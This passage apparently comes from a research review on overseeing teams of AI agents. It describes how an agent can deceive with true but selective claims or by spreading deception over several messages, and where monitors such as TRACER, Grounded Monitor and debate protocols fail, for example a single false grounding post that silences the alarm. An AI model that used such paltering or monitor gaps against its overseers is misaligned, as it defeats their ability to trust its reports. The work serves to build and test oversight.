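A true objection to a warrant can also mislead. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a single sentence about the scope of the evidence can overturn a model's correct answer, even when the source supports that sentence. So an overseer also has to judge how much a true caveat should change the conclusion. For example, "Nine days is too short to judge reliability" should count heavily against moving to Vendor B, while "The log covers only outages longer than a minute" may be just as true but make almost no difference.

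### What a checker must know to notice an omission

Every message leaves out most facts, so an overseer needs a way to tell which omissions matter. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) calls an omitted fact critical if revealing it would significantly change how plausible the implied conclusion is. In its example, a politician claims that unemployment is at its lowest in half a century and that this shows the government's policies are working. The politician omits that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and that many discouraged workers had dropped out of the count. Both facts are critical because they weaken the suggestion of economic success. The politician also omits that hiring was strong in hospitality and retail, but that omission isn't critical.

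A checker therefore has to predict what the reader will conclude, find what the message left out, and determine whether the missing fact would change that conclusion. Yi's results suggest that models are good at predicting the conclusion. Finding the missing fact is harder, because nothing in the message indicates what to search for. Researchers have tried to find it using several kinds of comparison.

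One way to catch a misleading omission is to compare the message with a list of what it should cover. Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues, in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, verify a text's atomic claims and also match them to the aspects of the subject a reader would expect. A company could write such a list for recommendations to change vendor, including the length of each vendor's record, the cost of moving and any contract penalties. The purchasing agent's message would fail on all three. Whoever uses the list doesn't need to know the missing fact, but the list only works for kinds of decision that someone has anticipated.

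An overseer can also compare a message with other accounts of the same events. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a system for news that finds reports from the same period and has a language model state what each report contains that a given sentence leaves out. For agents, the other accounts could be logs or colleagues' messages about the same vendor. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) describes a similar system that also infers why the writer left something out. Its instructions to the model describe omissions as intentional and serving the writer's narrative, which would be a bad assumption about honest agents that left things out only to keep a message short.

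Omissions are probably easiest to find when an agent summarises a document that the overseer also has. Yi describes a dataset built on this idea, MM-Misleading, which compares what readers would conclude from a news preview with what the full article supports.

In the vendor message, checking c3 reveals the missing date. Other omissions would be harder to find. If another department had dropped Vendor B last year over billing errors, no claim in the message would lead a checker to that department's files.

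### How well half-truth detectors work

Tang and colleagues built a system called TRACER that rechecks claims after an ordinary fact-checker has judged them. It works in four steps:

1. A trained model separates the evidence that the claim already reflects from the evidence it leaves out.
2. A language model infers the conclusion that the claim is meant to suggest.
3. The model lists assumptions that this conclusion needs, and asks of each one whether the conclusion would survive if it were false. If not, the system looks for omitted evidence that supports or contradicts that assumption.
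4. The model reconsiders the verdict in light of what the search found.

For the vendor message, the third step should produce the assumption that Vendor B's record is long enough to judge. That assumption is the warrant, so TRACER in effect searches for warrants and then for facts that undercut them.

In one test, the claim was that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy". An ordinary checker rated it true because bills had risen. TRACER inferred that the claim implied Obama's policies were the cause, found that electricity prices had risen faster under President Bush, and changed the verdict to half-true.

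The full test used 2,000 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, 406 of which counted as half-true. The ordinary checker, HiSS, splits claims into smaller ones and had an F1 of 44.4 for half-truths. Adding TRACER raised it to 60.5. With TRACER, the system caught 67% of the half-truths (about 271), up from 38% (about 154), but it also wrongly called about 219 other claims half-true. The share of its half-true verdicts that were right barely changed, from 54% to 55%.

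Tang and colleagues also added the steps to HiSS one at a time. Inferring the conclusion raised the F1 for half-truths to 50.9, and listing its assumptions raised it to 61.2. They then added a step to filter out assumptions the conclusion doesn't need. This lowered the half-truth F1 slightly, to 60.5, but raised the average F1 over true, half-true and false claims from 61.7 to 65.7 by removing irrelevant objections. An overseer would need that filter because honest messages also rest on many unstated assumptions.

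The rate of false alarms on honest messages is uncertain. Only 93 of the 2,000 claims were true and complete, and TRACER's F1 for those was 46.6. Most messages in a working team would presumably be true and complete, so even a modest false alarm rate would cause many unnecessary holds.

The test also made omissions easier to find than they would be in practice. TRACER's evidence came from PolitiFact articles, without the paragraphs that explain the rating. A journalist had already searched for facts relevant to each claim, so the evidence often included the fact that the claim left out. Recognising that fact's importance is still an achievement, but TRACER didn't have to find the fact first.

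An earlier result depends even more on such help. In *Beware of deception*, Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to sort PolitiFact claims into true, half-true and false, with an average F1 of 82%. But along with each claim, the classifier received one or two sentences chosen as most relevant from the fact-checker's justification. When it received the whole justification, its F1 was about 72%. These scores are not evidence that software could find the same half-truths from the claims alone.

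*Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes having several agents in fixed roles debate each claim to bring out what it omits. Debate could produce better questions about a message, but it could not produce the records needed to answer them.

An overseer can also ask the sender such a question, which forces a sender that has been paltering to either reveal the fact or lie. If the overseer asks the purchasing agent how long ago the company approved Vendor B, a truthful answer supplies c5, and a false answer is a single claim that the overseer can refute with the approval register. This works less well when only the sender knows the answer. If the purchasing agent ran its own test of Vendor B and left out a bad result, it could deny having run the test, and the overseer could refute the denial only with a log that the agent doesn't control.

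## What happens when the deception is spread over several messages or agents?

The signing agent could also get the facts about the two vendors from three colleagues. One reports Vendor A's two outages, another mentions the change of chief executive, and a third reports that Vendor B has had no outages since approval. None of them recommends anything, so the signing agent draws the conclusion itself. A checker that reads one message at a time finds a true claim in each, with no conclusion to question and no single sender to ask about the missing date.

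### Rumours built from true posts

A group at the University of Liverpool studied this problem with social media posts. In January, *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured it but tested no defence. In November, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) attempted to explain it and proposed a defence.

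Both papers use 1,090 rumours about six real events, such as the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. Language models selected true posts about each event and arranged them to suggest a rumour without stating it as fact. Another model, the reader, first reported what it concluded from the posts and how confident it was. It then saw the rumour and judged whether the posts supported it. By design, the posts never established the rumour, so a careful reader would have said no.

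Twelve of the 14 models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5 (42.4%) and the small Qwen2.5-3B (55.4%). In the Charlie Hebdo case, the posts placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, near the start of the attack and later reported his death. Both facts are true, but neither shows the order in which people died. All five readers still accepted that he was the first victim. In a case about a Sydney café siege, posts mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and most readers accepted that there were 13 hostages.

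The posts clearly caused most of the readers' belief in these rumours, though the readers might have believed some of them anyway. In a separate check on 158 of the rumours, three small models answered "true" 57% to 89% of the time after reading the posts, and at most 5.5% of the time when given the same instructions without the posts.

The January paper concluded that stronger reasoning makes models easier to mislead, but the evidence is mixed. Asking two small models to reason step by step raised their acceptance of the Charlie Hebdo rumours by about 3 and 7 points in the November figures. But in the GPT-4.1 family, acceptance fell from 85.5% for the smallest model to 65.9% for the largest. Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest model tested (October 2025), accepted the fewest rumours, so current frontier models may well do better.

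### Five readers of the same posts

For each rumour, five separate runs of a model read the same posts, and the researchers tried two ways of combining their answers. A majority vote still accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family. A judge that saw all the posts and all five reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The judge was a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had accepted 76.8% of the rumours when used as a reader, so a stronger judge might have rejected more of them.

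Agreement among these readers is not independent evidence, because everything they know about the rumour comes from the same posts. Write H for the rumour, F for the posts, and R₁ to R₅ for the five reports. If the readers have no other information about H, then

P(H | F, R₁, …, R₅) = P(H | F)

An overseer that has the posts therefore learns nothing more about the rumour by counting reports. If a report contains an argument that the overseer missed, the overseer should check that argument. Five matching verdicts only show that the posts reliably lead this model to this conclusion. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves more generally that if all agents see a question through the same representation, no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one.

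Using different models helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two answers is better. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten judges built from small open models had ρ = 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than five. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. An earlier paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language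 Models* (2025), also found that more accurate models have more similar errors.

Mixing strong and weak models gives more independent votes, but not necessarily better decisions. A panel of eleven frontier and open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone.

### Copies that pass for confirmation

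An agent can also count one report several times because it arrives from several senders. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested this with claims about invented people, so that no model could check them from memory. The models read news reports from invented outlets and judged whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of false claims they accepted.

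| Model | One report | Three copies | Three rewordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Copies strongly swayed the two smaller models, and the note made no significant difference to them. For the Gemini models, the increase from one report to three copies could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but also rejected every true claim. It had accepted most claims based on a single report, so it apparently treated the note as a warning about the claim itself. Results vary between models, and *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested discounted exact repetitions.

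Removing copies before the model reads them works better than adding a note. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed the models only one report from each group of detected copies. The models' acceptance of copied lies then fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, while their acceptance of true claims fell by at most about 4 points. A simpler rule, which accepted any claim with two apparently separate sources, let through 57% of the copied lies. A single missed copy counts as a second source, and the detector had a 92% chance of finding each copy, so the chance of missing at least one of ten copies is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

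That detector compares wording, and it missed every copy that a language model had rewritten. A second detector, which checks for new names, dates and figures, caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of pairs of real articles that shared a source, probably because journalists usually add details.

An overseer that logs what each agent reads can see that three agents all relied on Vendor B's status page and count them as one source, instead of guessing from their wording whether they share a source. The log won't help if two agents coordinate on a falsehood without copying each other. Metales and colleagues leave that problem unsolved.

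### What a second report from the same source is worth

Counting each source once can also throw away information. Two agents may read the same outage log and make different mistakes, in which case the second reading adds some information. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much extra readings are worth when each report is right 65% of the time. The table shows what three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and how confident they should make a reader who started at 50%.

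| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

Counting the source once is exactly right only in the last row. When Shao and colleagues told models to do this, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly. At a correlation of 0, the instruction made their answers worse, because their estimates without it were already nearly correct. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction at a correlation of 0, but better with exact copies.

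A model that recognises a shared source may still fail to discount the reports that rely on it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that give too much credit to several medical publications from the same clinical trial. In a simulation, *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) found that counting reports instead of their origins can make confidence badly wrong, and that the problem grows with the number of reports. An overseer should therefore record where each claim came from and let a program discount claims that share a source. The program would still need an estimate of how correlated the claims are. Shao and colleagues gave their models this estimate, but a company would have to guess or measure it.

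### Why the most influential message may be honest

An overseer might try to find the deception by looking for the message that changes the reader's mind most. Hu, He and colleagues tested this on six open models by showing a model each post alone and measuring how much it raised the model's belief in the rumour. The measure does find influential posts, since deleting the post with the largest effect from the full set reversed the model's acceptance of the rumour in 15.5% of misleading feeds, compared with 4.8% when they deleted another post at random.

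However, the posts' influence depended on context, and they didn't consistently raise belief in the rumour when the researchers moved them into ordinary feeds about the same events. The researchers also built artificial worlds in which a program could check whether a set of facts proves a conclusion. Some posts in misleading feeds swayed the model much more than others, but this was just as true of feeds that properly supported their conclusion. An alarm based on these differences, with its threshold set using short factual statements, would have flagged 81% to 100% of the well-supported feeds.

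This makes sense because good evidence ought to be influential. If a colleague reported that Vendor B had run for two years without an outage, that message would probably sway the signing agent more than any other. An overseer that held back the most influential message would often remove the best evidence.

### How Grounded Monitor works

Hu, He and colleagues therefore built Grounded Monitor, which checks how the posts support a conclusion. It needs a target, the claim that the reader is about to judge. A language model gives each post one of four labels. If the target is "The airport has closed", the labels would work as follows:

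- Grounding: the post would establish the target by itself if it were accurate, such as an official notice of the closure.
- Suggestive: the post makes the target plausible without establishing it, such as a report of stranded passengers.
- Undermining: the post is evidence against the target, such as a report that flights are landing normally.
- Irrelevant: the post has no bearing on the target.

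The monitor then sets the suggestive posts aside and checks whether anything still supports the target. In the version they tested, this amounts to asking whether there is at least one grounding post. The monitor also measures how strongly the feed promotes the target. With n posts, of which g are grounding, a suggestive and u undermining, the score is

s = (g + a − u) / ⌈n/2⌉

where ⌈n/2⌉ is half the number of posts, rounded up, and the monitor limits s to between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm if s is at least 0.5 and g is 0. The threshold is fairly low. In a feed of seven posts, two suggestive posts are enough if none is undermining.

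For the vendor messages, the target could be "Vendor B is more reliable than Vendor A". All three messages are suggestive and none is grounding, so s reaches its maximum of 1 and the monitor raises an alarm. This is correct here, but the monitor would also raise an alarm if Vendor B had a clean two-year record. A comparison needs a fact about each vendor, and the monitor never combines two messages into one proof, so it can't recognise a valid inference with several steps.

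The monitor also doesn't check whether a grounding post is accurate. One false post that states the target outright would switch off the alarm, so an overseer would have to verify the grounding posts as well.

### How often the alarm is right

The monitor raised an alarm on 91.1% of 158 misleading feeds and on 4.4% of 158 ordinary feeds about the same events. In this test, about 95% of the alarms were right, but half of the feeds were misleading. Suppose instead that 1 feed in 100 is misleading. Among 10,000 feeds, the results would be roughly these:

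| | Misleading | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 91 | 436 | 527 |
| No alarm | 9 | 9,464 | 9,473 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 91 of the 527 alarms, about 17%, would be right. For half of them to be right, nearly 5% of all feeds would have to be misleading. Alarms that are right about 17% of the time could still be useful if they only trigger a question to the agents, but they would be far too unreliable for blocking messages automatically.

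The true figure for a team of agents could be much lower. The ordinary feeds were random true posts in chronological order, and few of them related to the target, whereas agents' messages usually lead towards some conclusion. A fairer comparison uses 80 feeds that the researchers composed in the same way as the misleading ones, but for targets that were not rumours. These feeds promoted their targets about as strongly as the misleading feeds did. The monitor found direct support in only 38.8% of them, compared with 6.3% of the misleading feeds, so it would presumably have raised an alarm on most of the rest. If honest messages resembled these feeds, and every feed without direct support raised an alarm, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct at the same base rate.

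The need for multi-step inference explains only part of this weakness. Of the 80 targets, 72 stated a single fact, such as a death toll, and the monitor found direct support for only 40.3% of those. One likely reason is that the composing procedure tends to produce feeds that suggest the target rather than state it, even when the target is true. Honest agents often state their main point outright, which would help the monitor.

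### Whether the warning improves decisions

Hu, He and colleagues also tested whether the alarm helps readers. When the alarm went off, the reader saw a warning that no post established the target, and it could answer "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false". A decision counted as correct if the reader accepted a non-rumour target or declined to accept a rumour. Four small open models improved by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on feeds with the real names. They improved by 5.6 to 13.7 points when the researchers replaced the names with fictional ones and composed the feeds again to make readers less likely to recognise the events.

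These gains are less impressive when compared with a reader that never accepted anything, which would be correct 66.4% of the time because 158 of the 238 targets were rumours. With the monitor, the four models were correct 68.3% to 76.8% of the time on the feeds with fictional names, and less often on the original feeds. The test also introduced the warning and the new answer option together, and the warning told readers to choose "uncertain" if the posts merely suggested the target. Some of the improvement may therefore come from readers becoming more reluctant to accept anything. Testing the new option without the warning would have helped to separate the two effects.

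GPT-4.1-mini both composed the feeds and labelled the posts. The feeds were not designed to evade the monitor, and the test included neither a stronger labeller nor an adversary that knew about the monitor.

### Pooling claims across senders

To catch deception spread over several messages or agents, an overseer of an agent team needs to pool the claims from all senders that bear on one decision and keep track of each claim's source. Xie and colleagues' lineage graph already does much of this, but it compares claims with trusted facts, and in this kind of deception every claim would match those facts.

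*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from the same Liverpool group, describes a suitable record. A language model reads each message in a conversation and classifies what the message does, such as reporting an observation, proposing an explanation or revising an earlier claim. A program then updates a single map of the whole conversation, which shows who made each claim, which other claims it depends on and whether it still stands. A new statement passes only if everything it depends on still stands.

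When someone withdraws a claim, the program follows the links upwards and flags every conclusion that depends on it. In one scripted conversation, Alice chooses a tool for shared editing based on three assumptions. When one fails, the program flags her choice but not the team's decision about access rights. In 64 other cases with known links, this search found every affected step, while checking only one link up did so in just 13. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given only the relevant chain of steps, so the program's advantage in this test was mainly speed and cost.

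The map's accuracy depends on its links. In a test on a scripted 13-turn conversation, the best model classified messages with an F1 of 0.91, while a small Qwen model reached 0.59. A bigger difficulty is that the crucial link in a spread-out deception may not appear in any message, because the receiver inferred it.

The overseer should therefore also check the receiver's conclusion, ideally just before the agent acts on it. The signing agent would have to list the claims its decision is based on and mark which connections it inferred before it signs. Hu, He and colleagues similarly suggest recording which connections an agent added to its sources. The map would then show "Vendor B is more reliable than Vendor A" as the signing agent's own inference, based on messages from three colleagues. The overseer could merge claims with a common origin, check the rest, and ask whether Vendor B's record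 is long enough for the comparison.

The signing agent's list may be incomplete, since a model's stated reasons aren't always the ones that swayed it. For a high-stakes decision, the overseer could rerun the agent several times without one colleague's messages and see whether the decision changes. If it does, and those messages aren't on the list, the overseer has found an influence the agent didn't report.

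## Do claim lists and argument maps help an overseer judge correctly?

An overseer can have an accurate list of claims and still release a message it should have held. The final measure is how often the overseer decides correctly, which depends partly on whether a judge can check an argument piece by piece.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The debate is meant to help the judge, unlike the debates among agents described earlier. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

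Each reply targets a weak point in the previous one, so the debaters narrow the dispute instead of listing every argument. Suppose Alice gives a wrong count of the prime numbers below a million. She also has to give a count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge then only has to check whether that number is prime.

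In theory, a judge that can do only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent to point out flaws, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters chose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake them. Debate needs evidence that debaters can't fake, which for an overseer means a record that the agents can't alter.

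In the vendor case, an agent arguing for Vendor A would have a reason to look up when the company approved Vendor B. The dispute would then depend on one entry in the approval register.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and ran into paltering, where a dishonest debater could make only correct claims that were misleading together. The honest debater had no good reply because the rules allowed it to dispute only one claim. To address this, they added a question to each round about which answer the claims favour overall, and let the debaters argue about it. This is another reason to list the inference a message draws from its claims as a separate claim.

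### When nobody can find the faulty step

Barnes and Christiano had no solution for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can tell which step is wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests prove that it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater could split the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claim that each range contains none. The number has only two prime factors, so at least 998 of these claims are true. Even if a judge could check ten ranges chosen at random, it would have at most a 2% chance of finding a false claim. The honest debater can't identify a false claim without factoring the number.

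This argument looks suspicious, but Barnes and Christiano could construct less obvious ones for all the physics questions they studied. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, and one debater says it probably has no serious flaw while the other says it probably does.

An overseer can run into the same problem even when all its tools work. Suppose an agent recommends a software migration that succeeds only if 50 claims are all true. The extractor finds all 50, the graph links them correctly, and the evidence justifies 98% confidence in each. An overseer that accepts any claim above 95% would accept them all. But if errors are independent, the chance that all 50 claims are true is only 36%. If they aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, and the separate verdicts don't show where in that range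 it falls.

An overseer would avoid this problem if it could settle every claim with certainty, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-checkable version of an argument may be too long to write out, even when the AI's own calculation is short. The vendor message is an easier case, because anyone with access to the register can find the missing date. Obfuscation is more of a threat in long analyses and large code changes.

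### Giving probabilities instead of naming the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. One debater, the prover, splits its argument into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks a part and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen part until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge. When the prover is right about the direction of an error, it gains points in proportion to the error's size, and the estimator loses the same number.

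Suppose one of an argument's ten parts is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true part, for which the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the error is at most about 1 point. The prover therefore gains little by hiding the flaw, and the estimator can safely give the whole argument a low probability.

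Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, match any dishonest prover using a limited multiple of the prover's computing power. An honest prover is sure to win only if it knows the right answer for every part and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts rarely change the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

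For example, if two thirds of studies show that a drug works, the claim that most studies show this has ρ = 4. If each study had a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority result would flip at most 20% of the time. The migration argument has ρ = 50 because it needs all 50 claims, so a 2% chance of error in each could make the conclusion false every time.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. An overseer that followed the same principle would hold back some honest messages, including any that resembled the migration argument. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short or robust enough to check this way. If they are right, prover-estimator debate solves only part of the problem.

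The method could also require a lot of computation. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in each round, so the factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten. The proof is also about debaters in training. The researchers had to correct their definition of stability in a later version. An overseer could still use the idea by asking senders for arguments that would still hold if one or two of their claims were false.

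### Verdicts help until they are wrong

No published study seems to have tested whether claim lists or argument maps help people or models oversee agents' messages. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people judged other AI output.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence, and gave its reasoning and a verdict on each claim. Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided people.

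The researchers then showed different parts of the assistant's output to different groups of about 72 people each. On those 280 sentences, people who saw claim-by-claim verdicts with evidence and reasoning were 86% accurate when the assistant was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When the assistant was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided people. Overall, the verdicts did not significantly improve accuracy.

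Showing people only search results and quoted evidence worked better, raising overall accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. They were right 79.3% of the time when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and 64.0% when it was wrong, compared with 61.5% unaided. For doubtful claims, an overseer's software should therefore probably show the log entry without the verdict. Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's verdict when its confidence was high. Combining those verdicts with a majority vote of people who saw the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set.

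One group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Seeing both didn't help people when the assistant was right or hurt them when it was wrong, perhaps because they ignored both outputs. The two sides couldn't reply to each other, so this didn't test narrowing a dispute step by step.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided people were right 82.7% of the time on the full set. On the doubtful sentences, showing evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate. A company would need to keep testing its overseers, because a tool that helps beginners may make them less accurate once they have experience.

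### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, in which 80 people checked claims. The participants were faster with a language model's explanations than with search results, and similarly accurate, but they trusted the explanations too much when these were wrong. Showing both was no better than showing search results alone. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that explanations meant to deceive lowered people's accuracy on news headlines by 14 percentage points compared with no feedback.

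Arguments on both sides may help an overseer judge correctly. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
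|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance. Even with arguments on both sides, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

A claim list can also lower people's trust in a model without changing how much of its writing they keep. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle et al., 2026), 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edited AI-written drafts about Mars missions and could ask a chatbot about the source papers. One version of the software split the chatbot's answers into claims, matched them to claims in the papers, and listed relevant claims that the answers had left out. The other only linked passages to their sources. Average trust in the model was lower with the claim list,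 at 3.68 compared with 4.22 on a seven-point scale, but people kept about as much of the draft, 75% compared with 73%. The study measured how much they kept by counting changed words, so it doesn't show whether the edits made the drafts more accurate.

The list of omitted claims is the part most relevant to the vendor message. If the approval register were among the sources, a similar list could show the signing agent that the purchasing agent had left out the date.

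### Argument maps compared with text

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested argument maps on 204 people. Each person answered 15 questions, saw an AI explanation for each, and could then change their answer. Five of the explanations defended a wrong answer. Some people saw the explanations as maps of premises, objections and conclusions, while others read the same content as organised text.

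On hard verbal logic puzzles, people who saw argument maps followed wrong explanations 20 percentage points less often and corrected errors 18 points more often. The benefit was mostly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Maps made no clear difference on easy puzzles. On visual pattern puzzles, people who saw maps corrected errors 23 points less often and were more likely to reject correct explanations.

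People's preferences poorly predicted what helped them. They found maps less satisfying than text for the word puzzles but more satisfying for the visual ones. Designers of an overseer should measure how well people decide with each display instead of asking which one they like.

Agents' messages are more like the word puzzles, which is encouraging. But each puzzle contained all the facts needed to solve it, so a careful reader could notice if the map left one out. The vendor message doesn't contain the approval date, so a reader couldn't find the omission by checking the map against the message. The maps were also unusually accurate, because the model that wrote the reasoning also drew the map. A map that an overseer extracts from someone else's message would have many more missing and false links.

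There seems to be no published comparison of how model judges decide when given plain text, a claim list or an argument map. *Glassbox* (2026) tests whether models answer less accurately when they also produce an argument map. Accuracy mostly stayed close to that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with a drop of about 5 points in the worst cases. The paper does not test whether such maps help people find errors inserted on purpose, leaving that for later work.

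### What a missing label seems to mean

Labels on some claims can also change how readers see the others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 people 24 news headlines, half of them false. One group saw no labels, while a second saw warnings on six of the false headlines. The second group found those six somewhat less believable than the first group did, but found the unlabelled headlines, both true and false, more believable. In the implied truth effect, readers take the lack of a warning as a sign that someone has checked the item.

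That inference can be reasonable. Suppose a reader gives a headline a probability p of being true and thinks that checkers catch a share c of false ones. If checkers never label a true headline as false, the probability that an unlabelled headline is true is

p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

If half of all headlines are false and checkers catch and label half of the false ones, an unlabelled headline has a 67% chance of being true. If checkers catch only 10% of the false ones, that chance is just 53%, so a reader who overestimates how much checkers catch will trust unlabelled headlines too much.

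In a second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would share. Labelling some true headlines "TRUE" and some false ones "FALSE" removed and slightly reversed the effect, because a missing label now suggested that nobody had checked the headline. An overseer that marks only false claims should therefore also mark confirmed and unchecked ones. Explaining the labels in advance may not be enough, since *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that the effect persists even when people know the labelling policy.

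Ticks create a different problem. In the vendor message, ticks on c1, c2 and c3 could make the unticked recommendation, c4, look sounder too. Neither the step from c3 to c4 nor the missing approval date is on the list, so neither can be marked with a warning. Pennycook and colleagues studied separate headlines, so it is uncertain how strongly this would affect a reader of connected claims, or whether language models would react the same way.

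Ticks are good evidence that a sender isn't lying, but almost no evidence about whether the sender is paltering, which means misleading with true claims. Suppose 80% of messages are honest, 10% contain lies and 10% palter. Suppose also that every claim gets a tick in 90% of the honest messages, 90% of the paltering ones and 10% of the lying ones. Then about 1% of the fully ticked messages contain lies, but about 11% palter, compared with 10% of all messages.

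Each tick should therefore be labelled with exactly what the checker confirmed. For c3, the label could be "no outages in the nine days since approval". The recommendation needs a separate label, such as "nobody has checked whether these facts justify moving".
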